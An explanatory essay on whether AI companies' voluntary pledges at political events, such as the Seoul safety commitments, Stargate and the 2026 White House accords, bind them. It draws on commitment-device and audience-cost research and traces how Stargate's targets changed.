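# Do public pledges at political events bind AI companies?

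## Kinds of pledge and what counts as being bound

Since 2023, AI companies have made public promises at events hosted by presidents and prime ministers. Some concern money and infrastructure, such as how much a company will invest in data centres or who will pay for their electricity. Others concern how a company will test the safety of its most capable models and what it will do if the tests go badly. Most of these promises carry no legal penalty for breaking them, and people disagree about whether they change anything, partly because "bind" can mean several things.

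On 21 January 2025, President Donald Trump, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House. The new company would build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Son put the starting sum at $100 billion and the goal at $500 billion over four years (Gerut, 2025, *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*). Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the sites. Ellison said about ten data centres were already under construction in Texas.

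On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments opened a summit in Seoul by announcing that sixteen AI companies had agreed to a common text on safety. The companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and one of them, Zhipu.ai, was Chinese. Each was to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, calling the agreement "a world first".

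### Terms

A pledge is a company's public promise about its future conduct, whatever its legal force. What anyone can later hold against the company depends largely on the exact wording. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which OpenAI and SoftBank published on the day of the ceremony, states that the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" and that "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." The company could drop its intention to invest the $500 billion without having said anything false, but the statement about the $100 billion is an outright promise to begin immediately.

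Stargate was a staged announcement, meaning a corporate plan that companies make public at an event that a government hosts and takes credit for. The companies write the plan, decide how much to pledge, and may also choose the date. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that OpenAI chose its date to take "full advantage of the current political publicity frenzy".

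The companies at Seoul made voluntary commitments, which are written pledges that a government asks companies to accept and that carry no penalty of their own. A signatory is a company that has accepted a given set of commitments, even if it didn't physically sign anything. At Seoul, the two governments announced that the companies had agreed. Because every signatory accepts the same words, outsiders can compare sixteen companies against one text, which they can't do with a staged announcement.

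One event can produce both joint pledges and pledges by a single company. In March 2026 seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to cover the cost of new power generation for their data centres. At the same ceremony Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, also promised that her company would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power for the supercomputer of its AI business, xAI. Her remarks appear in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*.

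The safety pledges mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The official texts draw the line in different places. In July 2023, seven companies made promises to the White House about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (quoted from the full text in Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Read literally, this definition leaves out a model that only equals the best existing one. The Seoul text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), avoids that gap by covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

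Each company at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. The main provisions of a framework are its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it requires a stated response, such as tighter security or a halt. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

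### The events from July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Host | Companies | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House (Biden) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety, security and transparency of frontier models |
| November 2023 | United Kingdom, summit at Bletchley Park | Leading AI developers | Testing of models before release |
| 21 May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea, summit in Seoul | Sixteen companies | Safety frameworks and thresholds |
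| 26 July 2024 | White House (Biden) | Apple | Joins the 2023 commitments |
| 21 January 2025 | White House (Trump) | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX | Stargate: investment in data centres |
| February 2025 and February 2026 | France (Paris) and India (New Delhi), later summits in the same series | Seoul signatories and others | Paris was the due date for the safety frameworks |
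| September 2025 | United Kingdom, around President Trump's state visit | OpenAI, Nvidia, Nscale | Stargate UK: data centres in Britain |
| March 2026 | White House (Trump) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Ratepayer Protection Pledge: data centres' electricity costs |
| 4 August 2026 | White House (Trump) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Government review of frontier models before release |
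| 29 September 2026 | White House (Trump) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside auditors, board review |
| 3 December 2026 | White House task force | The same six (xAI as part of SpaceX) | Dates for the September promises |

Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the 2023 text, the Seoul text, the electricity pledge and the accord of September 2026. Comparing these four pledges, made over three years, can show whether the early promises made the later ones any stricter. Anthropic's promise in its own safety framework to pause under certain conditions also belongs with these pledges, although no government hosted it. Anthropic withdrew that promise in 2026.

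### What each side gains

Pledges give governments immediate credit. The White House called the electricity pledge "a major victory for energy affordability" before any company had done anything under it. Pledges are also quick to arrange. Trump announced that one in his State of the Union address and had seven signatures about a week later. At Seoul, two governments got companies based in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere to agree to one text, which no single parliament could have imposed on all of them.

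The most obvious gain for the companies is goodwill, which they need for their data centres. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe grassroots opposition to new sites from both parties, and report Trump's claim that the executives had agreed to respond with money for local schools or steps to cut energy costs. Some companies also get help with permits or power, as Stargate's backers did when Trump promised his executive orders. Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, said the electricity pledge gave companies like hers "the certainty we need to keep up the momentum". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, presented the pledge as a better approach than Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres.

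A pledge can also delay regulation. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the September 2026 accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed and Congress was deadlocked on. Hours before the signing, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development. This doesn't prove that the companies signed to avoid a law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been publicly calling for a slowdown, and he told reporters after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

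The timing of these gains matters more than the motives, which are hard to establish. Both sides get most of what they want on the day of the event, but the company has to spend money and effort over the following years to keep its promise. Complaining later is also awkward for the host, because a government that has claimed a victory draws attention to its own failure when it points out a breach.

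### Four questions about a pledge

When people argue over whether a pledge "worked", they are usually answering different questions:

1. Did the company keep it?
2. Would the company have done the same thing anyway?
3. What would breaking it have cost?
4. Did it lead to a later, stronger obligation?

**Follow-through** is the extent to which a company later did what its pledge said. It is easier to check for some promises than for others. The six companies in the September accord promised "robust internal controls", with no date and no obvious test. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, so on 1 January anyone can ask them for the auditor's name. But the December agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

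Conditional promises are harder still to judge. At Seoul the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can go for years without facing that situation, so its clean record is little evidence of what it would do if the situation arose. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science evolved, provided they explained the change in public. A company that loosens a threshold and publishes its reasons has therefore arguably kept the letter of its promise.

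Sometimes outsiders cannot read the promise. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the August 2026 meeting agreed to a voluntary framework under which they could submit a model to the government for up to 30 days before release, and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. The officials involved may be able to judge whether the companies follow through, but nobody else can.

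**Doing it anyway.** Additionality is the part of the follow-through that would not have happened without the pledge:

additionality = what the company did − what it would have done without the pledge

A company can keep a pledge without the pledge changing what it does. Suppose a company has always spent two weeks testing each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. At a summit, its chief executive publicly pledges to do the same for every new model. Over the next three years, the company releases ten models and tests each one for two weeks. Its follow-through is perfect, but its additionality is zero because it would have done the same testing without the summit.

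Suppose a rival that used to test about three models in ten signs the same pledge, then releases ten models and tests seven. It has broken the pledge three times, so any compliance scorecard will rank it well below the first company. But if it would otherwise have kept testing at its old rate, the pledge led it to test about four more models, while the first company's pledge added none.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done had it not signed a pledge. One can compare its conduct before and after signing, but companies also change for other reasons. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is also possible, but the companies that sign are likely to be those that have to change little to comply.

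There are many hints that real companies, like the invented one, pledge to do what they are already doing. According to the Seoul press release, companies were asked to provide safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI compared the commitments in that release to the Preparedness Framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. Google's president, Ruth Porat, said the electricity pledge affirmed a "long-held commitment". Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies in the September 2026 accord were already taking some of the steps in one form or another, or had promised them before. This evidence should be given less weight because companies making public pledges have good reason to say they were already behaving well. Even so, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who credits a pledge with a company's good conduct, who should be able to point to something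 the company started, stopped or sped up.

A pledge with no additionality today may still gain some later. Suppose that in the fourth year the first company is racing a competitor and would lose its lead if it spent two weeks on testing. Without the pledge, it would skip the tests. If it runs them because it promised to, the pledge has started to constrain it after three years of having no effect.

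**Losses from a breach.** That fourth year is when the losses from breaking a promise matter. A company that looks only to its own interest keeps a pledge when it would lose more than it gains by breaking it. Voluntary commitments carry no penalty of their own, so the loss has to come from customers, staff, investors, an offended government or perhaps a court. The size of such losses is a subject of research on commitment devices (arrangements by which someone ensures that breaking a promise later will be damaging or impossible) and on audience costs (what a promiser loses when those who heard the promise punish its breach).

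Trump called the September accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. At the electricity signing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Trump that the companies were "making themselves accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people". That accountability could matter a lot to a company that needs federal permits, or hardly at all if the president has turned to other things. Only cases where keeping the promise became expensive can help settle which, because a company might have complied in easy years anyway.

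A weak pledge might still matter as a first step toward something stronger. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that President Biden's executive order on AI "built on" the voluntary commitments of fifteen companies. The signatories of the September 2026 accord acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

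An obligation can become stronger by becoming more precise, by carrying worse consequences if broken, or by becoming law. The December dates only make the pledges more precise. They are still voluntary, and for the board review the companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027, according to the White House wording quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. "Built on" is the government's description of its own executive order. It shows only that the order came after the pledges, and Biden might have issued much the same order without them.

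A pledge can also make a law less likely, because a legislator who might have voted for one may decide that the companies are already dealing with the problem. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". If companies visibly break a pledge, the same legislator may conclude that a law is needed, so a broken pledge could do more to bind companies than one they kept.

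## Research on how public promises bind people and governments

In the 1950s the United States threatened to answer even minor attacks on its allies with nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that this threat was hard to believe, because carrying it out would have brought Soviet retaliation on the United States itself. A president might well have given up the ally instead. Reiter (2025) explains in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* how Schelling found a solution in the economics of bargaining.

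Suppose a buyer tells a seller that she will pay at most $200. The seller has little reason to believe her, because buyers say this whether or not it is true. But if she can prove that she has brought only $200 and has no other way to pay, the seller must accept $200 or lose the sale. She gets a better price because she can no longer pay more.

Schelling argued that a government could make a threat believable by ensuring that backing down would be impossible or very damaging. The aim was "to leave as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". The small American force in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the deaths of its soldiers would have made it much harder for a president to stay out of the war.

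An AI company that promises to halt work on a dangerous model has a similar problem. Outsiders can foresee that halting would be expensive and that the company would have good reason to look for a way to back out. On Schelling's account, they should believe the promise only if the company has already made backing out impossible or more damaging to itself than halting.

### Hard and soft devices

People also bind themselves against their own future weakness, for instance by cutting up their credit cards. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) review research on such commitment devices in *Commitment Contracts*. They call a device hard if it imposes a large economic penalty for failure or removes the option to fail, and soft if the consequences of failure are mainly psychological. For example, a savings account is a hard device if the customer forfeits interest after missing a monthly deposit, while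 an ordinary account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation" is a soft one. Many devices fall in between.

In one example, a runner named Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. Suppose that halfway through, she values running the rest at $200 but would pay $700 to avoid the effort. She would walk if she had no contract, but walking would now cost her $1,000, so she runs. If she would pay $1,500 to avoid the effort, she would walk and lose the $1,000. A penalty works only if it is large enough to outweigh the temptation, and Rachel has to guess how strong that temptation will be before she sets out.

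Bryan and colleagues also point out that the later Rachel may be better informed than the earlier one, since she can feel how hard the running is. Holding her to the contract could then leave her worse off. AI companies use much the same argument when they reserve the right to revise their safety frameworks as the science evolves. The argument is fair, but a company that no longer wants to keep its promise can also use it, and outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a company has learned something new or just wants to get out of its promise.

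Soft commitment devices are common and often fail. Bryan and colleagues cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007. Of these, 52% were confident they would succeed, but only 12% did. A pledge at a signing ceremony is more like a resolution than Rachel's contract, unless someone will penalize the company for breaking it.

Bryan and colleagues would not count most such pledges as commitment devices, because they exclude arrangements that people make to influence others or for an immediate benefit, such as the goodwill from a signing ceremony. Schelling's broader idea covers promises to others and so fits companies better, but the narrower definition is still useful because someone who signs for an immediate benefit may have no plan to protect from temptation.

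*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, a 2006 paper by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, describes a field experiment in the Philippines that provides evidence that a hard device can change behaviour. The researchers worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank, and randomly divided its clients into three groups. Half were assigned to receive an offer of a new savings account, a quarter to receive a visit encouraging them to save more in their existing accounts, and a quarter to receive no visit. The new account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one and differed only in that clients could not withdraw their money, except in an emergency, until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen.

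Marketers offered the account to 710 clients, and 202 of them (28.4%) opened one. After twelve months, average savings in the group assigned to the offer, including everyone who turned the account down, had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in the group that received no visit. The difference was about 81% of clients' initial savings.

Half of the new accounts held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Clients who were offered the account did not save significantly more on average than clients who only received a visit encouraging them to save, although they were about six percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all. Some of the effect may therefore have come from the visit.

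Still, the account restricted its owners in a way that no AI pledge at a summit has. The bank held the money and could refuse a withdrawal, whereas the companies at Seoul gave nobody the power to stop a model's release.

The size of a penalty matters too, and people may be poor at choosing their own. *When Commitment Fails*, a later Philippine study, tested a savings account with fixed instalments that let clients set their own penalty for default. Average savings rose sharply among those offered the account, but more than half of the clients who opened one defaulted. AI companies also write much of their own commitments, including the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

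### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon turned Schelling's idea into a formal model of how leaders convince other governments that they mean what they say. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two methods. Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they spend resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops.

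If an AI company spends $20 million on a laboratory for safety testing, the purchase is evidence that it means to test its models, since a company with no such plan would be unlikely to spend the money. But the $20 million is a sunk cost, gone whether or not the company tests its next model, so the purchase does little to hold it to testing later, beyond making each test cheaper. If the company instead signs a contract to pay $20 million to a charity if it ever releases an untested model, it pays nothing as long as it keeps its word, and skipping the tests becomes $20 million more expensive. A public pledge is meant to work like the contract, with the company's reputation at stake instead of money.

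In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff by sending a costly signal and then backing down. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands brings a greater risk of war. But the model assumes that audiences will punish a leader who backs down, so other researchers had to test whether real audiences do.

### Do audiences punish broken promises?

The classic example of an audience cost is the loss a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) gave the first direct evidence of it, using experiments within surveys of the American public. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out of the conflict, and in another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both,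 so the main difference was the empty threat.

Tomz found that disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher among respondents who read about an empty threat. The penalty grew when the president had escalated further before backing down, and was especially clear among politically active citizens. Tomz also found preliminary evidence that respondents were worried about the reputation of the country or its leader.

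So people do seem to dislike a broken promise for its own sake, but the experiment doesn't show whether they dislike it enough to change a leader's decision. Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that it did not compare the harm of backing down with the harm of going to war. A president might accept a large drop in approval to avoid a long war. Similarly, a company might accept a week of bad press to avoid losing its lead over a competitor.

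Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason was that leaders rarely make threats clear enough for anyone to show that they failed to carry them out. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After the missiles were discovered, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said privately that the administration had only said it would act, and then asked how. Surveillance and a naval blockade could both count as acting.

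Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about what leaders did than about whether it matched what they had said. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it. When President Clinton threatened to invade Haiti in 1994, only 31% of Americans supported an intervention, so most voters would presumably have been relieved had he backed down.

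Leaders who want to abandon a clear threat can often explain that circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Other survey experiments, which Snyder and Borghard cite, found that audience costs shrink dramatically when the president can point to new information.

Snyder and Borghard address the objection that leaders who fear punishment will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so historians would see few punishments even if audiences were very strict. They reply that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can see what happened to them next. They count the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case where the public did not punish its government for backing down. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate audience costs, because a survey puts the broken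 threat directly in front of respondents and ordinary news coverage may not.

Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one the public can't reliably learn whether a leader's policy succeeded or failed. But the press can report little about a promise it has not seen, such as the August 2026 framework for government review of models, which the Trump administration did not plan to publish.

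The experiments and the history can be reconciled. People hold a broken promise against someone when they know about it and the outcome is otherwise the same. In real crises, they often don't know about it, or the promise was vague, or they prefer the outcome of breaking it. All three can apply to AI pledges. A phrase like "will aim", in the December 2026 agreement, makes it hard for critics to show that a pledge was broken. Customers who enjoy using a new model may not mind that its developer released it earlier than promised.

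Snyder and Borghard study only threats that leaders made during a crisis, so their findings may not apply to most safety pledges, which are promises made well in advance.

### Costly signals from AI companies

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this research to AI in 2023, in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their report covers both governments and companies, and adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's pair:

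| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only after breaking the promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over the following years | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later gains may offset them | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

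CSET classifies public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, but this doesn't show that the commitments work. Somebody still has to impose the cost when a company breaks one. CSET also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. For example, a minister might assume that an executive fears a public rebuke, when the executive is far more worried about a competitor's next release.

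In one of the report's case studies, Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET treats the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic could not get the lost time back. Dario Amodei later said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that the company had worried about setting off an arms race. Giving up a head start is more convincing than stating a willingness to do so. It is harder to infer what Anthropic would give up a few years later, with much more money at stake.

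Patell and Guest (2026) describe two reasons why such inferences can fail. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines whether the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. First, the gains from breaking a promise may grow until they exceed any plausible audience cost. Second, intentions change, because new people take over or the existing ones change their minds.

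Both difficulties apply to companies. Suppose that keeping a pledge to delay a model would cost a company $10 million in the year it makes the pledge and $1 billion three years later. If breaking the pledge would do $100 million of damage to the company's reputation, the pledge protects the public at first but stops doing so once delay costs more than that. The chief executive who made the pledge may also have left by then.

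Patell and Guest also note that states usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings. A government that expects to issue permits to a company for years can hold the company to its promises in the same way, if it is willing to.

### Whether one promise leads to the next

Even a weak pledge might matter if it made a company more likely to accept a stronger one. Psychologists call the equivalent in individuals the foot-in-the-door effect. *Compliance Without Pressure*, a 1966 paper by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, demonstrated it with two experiments in Palo Alto, California.

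In the first experiment, a caller asked housewives a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, the caller asked them to let five or six men into the house for two hours to list all its household products. Of the 36 women who had answered the questions, 19 agreed, compared with 8 of another 36 whom nobody had called before.

In another group, which is more relevant to pledges, the caller asked 36 women whether they would answer the questions, thanked those who agreed, and never asked the questions. Later, 12 of the 36 accepted the large request, only four more than among the women who had received no earlier call. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the effect seems to have come from doing the small favour, and little from agreeing to do it.

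The second experiment produced a larger effect. Researchers first made a small request of some residents, such as displaying a tiny sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked these residents, and others who had received no earlier request, to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. About 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the tiny sign. Nearly half agreed even when the first request had concerned a different cause. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who go along with a small request come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

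Other experiments point the opposite way. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues found that people can become less likely to act on an intention when someone else takes notice of it. In one experiment, law students wrote down their intention to make good use of their opportunities to study. The experimenter read some students' intentions and ignored the others'. The students could then work on legal cases for as long as they liked, up to a limit, and those whose intentions the experimenter had read gave up sooner. Gollwitzer and colleagues propose that recognition from someone else made these students feel they were already on their way to being lawyers, which took away some of their reason to work.

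These findings are compatible because Freedman and Fraser found the clearest effect among people who had already done something, whereas Gollwitzer's students had only said they would. If something similar is true of AI companies, a company that has hired testers and published results should be more willing to accept a stricter pledge than one that has only attended a ceremony.

### From persons and states to companies

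There are good reasons to doubt that public promises bind companies in the same way they bind people. The psychological explanations depend on one person making a promise, remembering it and feeling something about it. In a company, the chief executive may sign the pledge while a product manager decides whether to skip a test, and neither may feel the other's embarrassment. A company has no self-image to protect, but its employees do, and some may have joined because of its promises on safety. If they threaten to resign over a breach, the company faces a fairly serious practical penalty for breaking its pledge.

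Gollwitzer's effect also has to be adapted for companies, which can't feel prematurely satisfied. A company can, however, gain goodwill from a pledge before doing any of the work, and this similarly weakens its incentive to follow through.

The research on governments has a different limitation, which is that voters can remove a president at the next election, whereas a company's customers can only stop buying and may not know what it pledged at a summit two years earlier. But companies can bind themselves in ways that are hard for most individuals, such as writing a promise into a contract, giving an outside auditor access, or requiring a board vote to change a policy. Studies of pledges in other industries test more directly how companies behave.

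### A small model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that a company looks only at costs and picks the cheapest of three courses:

- keep the pledge, at a cost of C;
- break it quietly, at an expected cost of qL, where q is the chance that people recognise the breach and L is the loss if they do;
- revise it openly, at a cost of R, which includes the criticism for doing so.

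The company keeps the pledge if C is below both qL and R. Suppose that keeping it costs 50 and that a recognised breach would cost 100:

| q | qL | R | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 | Revises the pledge openly |
| 0.2 | 20 | 90 | Breaks it quietly |
| 0.8 | 80 | 10 | Revises the pledge openly |
| 0.8 | 80 | 90 | Keeps it |

Better monitoring, which raises q from 0.2 to 0.8, makes no difference while R is 10, because the company can change its promise instead of breaching it. Anthropic's open withdrawal in 2026 of its promise to pause may be an example of a low R. Raising the penalty for revision does not help on its own either. With q at 0.2, raising R from 10 to 90 leads the company to breach its promise quietly instead of revising it openly. This is arguably worse, because the public still believes in a promise that the company has dropped.

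Snyder and Borghard's findings suggest that q and R are often low, because vague wording makes a breach hard to recognise and an appeal to changed circumstances lets a pledge be revised with little penalty. An earlier pledge can help a later one by changing q, R or C. For example, C is lower for a new testing pledge if the company has already hired testers.

C can also rise. If a race with a competitor raises it from 50 to 85, the company in the last row will quietly break a pledge it had always kept, because 85 is more than the expected loss of 80.

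## The Stargate investment pledges in the United States and Britain

OpenAI took part in two similar staged announcements in 2025. It launched Stargate at the White House in January. In September, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, it unveiled Stargate UK with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. By November 2026, the American project included one of the largest AI data centres in the world. OpenAI had paused the British project in April 2026, before construction started at its main site. Both plans had government backing and plenty of publicity at launch, so something other than the ceremony probably explains most of the difference.

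### What the partners promised in Washington

Accounts of the American pledge differ on the number of jobs and the deadline. In their written statement, OpenAI and SoftBank promised $500 billion over four years and "hundreds of thousands of American jobs". According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Trump told the audience that the new company would invest at least $500 billion and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". Just Security also reported that Masayoshi Son promised to reach $500 billion within five years, while Gerut reported four. Whether the pledge can be called broken in January 2029 will therefore depend on which version is used.

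The partners also said in the same statement that they still had to "finalize definitive agreements" with one another. SoftBank was to have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, but this arrangement did not last.

Part of the project began before the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the first land clearing at the main site, in Abilene, Texas, to May 2024, almost eight months before the ceremony. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The site also had a substation from 2022, which an expansion in 2024 made big enough to power the first two buildings. Those buildings would almost certainly have gone up without the White House event, so the pledge added nothing in their case.

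It is less clear whether the ceremony affected the other buildings. Ellison expected the ten data centres already under way in Texas to become twenty. The Abilene campus has eight buildings, and Crusoe, which built it, started the third and fourth only in March 2025, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ellison may have been counting differently. But if Cleanview's date is right, work on most of the campus began after the ceremony, which could in principle have contributed to it.

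### How the target changed

The January statement gives no figure for electrical capacity, the industry's usual measure of data centres. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) describes the January commitment as one to invest $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure". One gigawatt is the demand of nearly a million homes.

On 23 September 2025 the partners announced five more sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and an unnamed Midwestern state. In a joint statement published by SoftBank (2025), they put Stargate at nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment over three years. They also expected to be "securing" the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. A company can secure capacity by signing a contract, before it has invested the money.

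They missed that date. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarises an investigation by the technology news site The Information, which found that OpenAI had not secured 10 gigawatts through SoftBank and Oracle by the end of the year.

Four months later OpenAI announced that it had passed the target. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), dated 29 April, describes the January 2025 pledge as a commitment to "securing 10GW" in the United States by 2029 and does not mention the $500 billion. OpenAI had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 of these came from Amazon. Amazon was not among the companies at the White House, and without its share the total would have been about 8 gigawatts.

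Within fifteen months, a promise to spend a sum of money had become a promise to sign contracts, which OpenAI kept almost three years early. OpenAI never announced a revision. Each statement presents the current version as though it were the original, so readers have no reason to notice the change unless they go back to the January text.

The 7 gigawatts announced in September 2025 also included projects that did not go ahead. OpenAI dropped a 600-megawatt "potential expansion" near Abilene in March 2026. The partners had also described a data centre in Lordstown, Ohio, as on track to operate in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the American sites published that April, found some cleared land there but no large-scale data centre construction. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers and other data centre equipment, and the town has since banned future data centres.

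### Announced, contracted, financed and operating

Much of the confusion about Stargate comes from treating four different quantities as one.

| Quantity | What has to be true | Stargate's position |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has named a sum or a site in public | $500 billion; over 9 GW planned at seven US sites (April 2026), then a further campus in Ohio |
| Contracted | The parties have signed agreements | 10 GW (April 2026); a 20-year lease in Ohio (August 2026) |
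| Financed | Someone has paid, lent or guaranteed the money | Oracle's bonds of 2025; Nvidia's backing for 4.25 GW in Ohio |
| Operating | The computers are running | About 824 MW at Abilene (November 2026) |

Announced and contracted capacity can both grow very quickly because they need only a statement or a signature, but financing was harder to get. After the White House event, OpenAI employees scouted the country for sites where the company could build its own campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, but it could not borrow on competitive terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. Lenders were reluctant to back billion-dollar projects from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model, which suggests that they gave the ceremony little weight.

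OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank separately. By February 2026 the joint venture that Trump had introduced as "a new American company" had no staff and was not developing any data centres. The three partners had argued for months about who would control what. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* reports that OpenAI and SoftBank settled the ownership of one Texas site only after a very long session in Tokyo. SoftBank would own and develop it, while OpenAI would control the design and sign a long lease. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first party Stargate data centers* cites the Financial Times's conclusion that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture. According to The Information, people in the industry, including some at OpenAI, had been joking for a year that Stargate was more a "vibe"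 than a master plan. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) calls Stargate a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data centre plans.

Oracle took on much of the burden. In July 2025 it agreed with OpenAI to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a partnership the two companies valued at over $300 billion over five years. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. It sold bonds twice in the second half of 2025, and some of its investors complained that statements in the first offering had misled them. Oracle and OpenAI reportedly share the cost of delays and overruns.

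Tom's Hardware describes the $300 billion as computing that OpenAI will buy from Oracle. If the partners counted it towards their $400 billion, a large part of the "investment" is OpenAI's future bill for using data centres, which it will have to pay out of revenue or new funding. That is a real obligation, but it does not mean the partners have $400 billion to build with.

In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio, on the site of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own it, with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure, including a $33 billion power plant. The terms appear in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032, so much of this capacity will probably arrive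 after the four-year period OpenAI named in January 2025.

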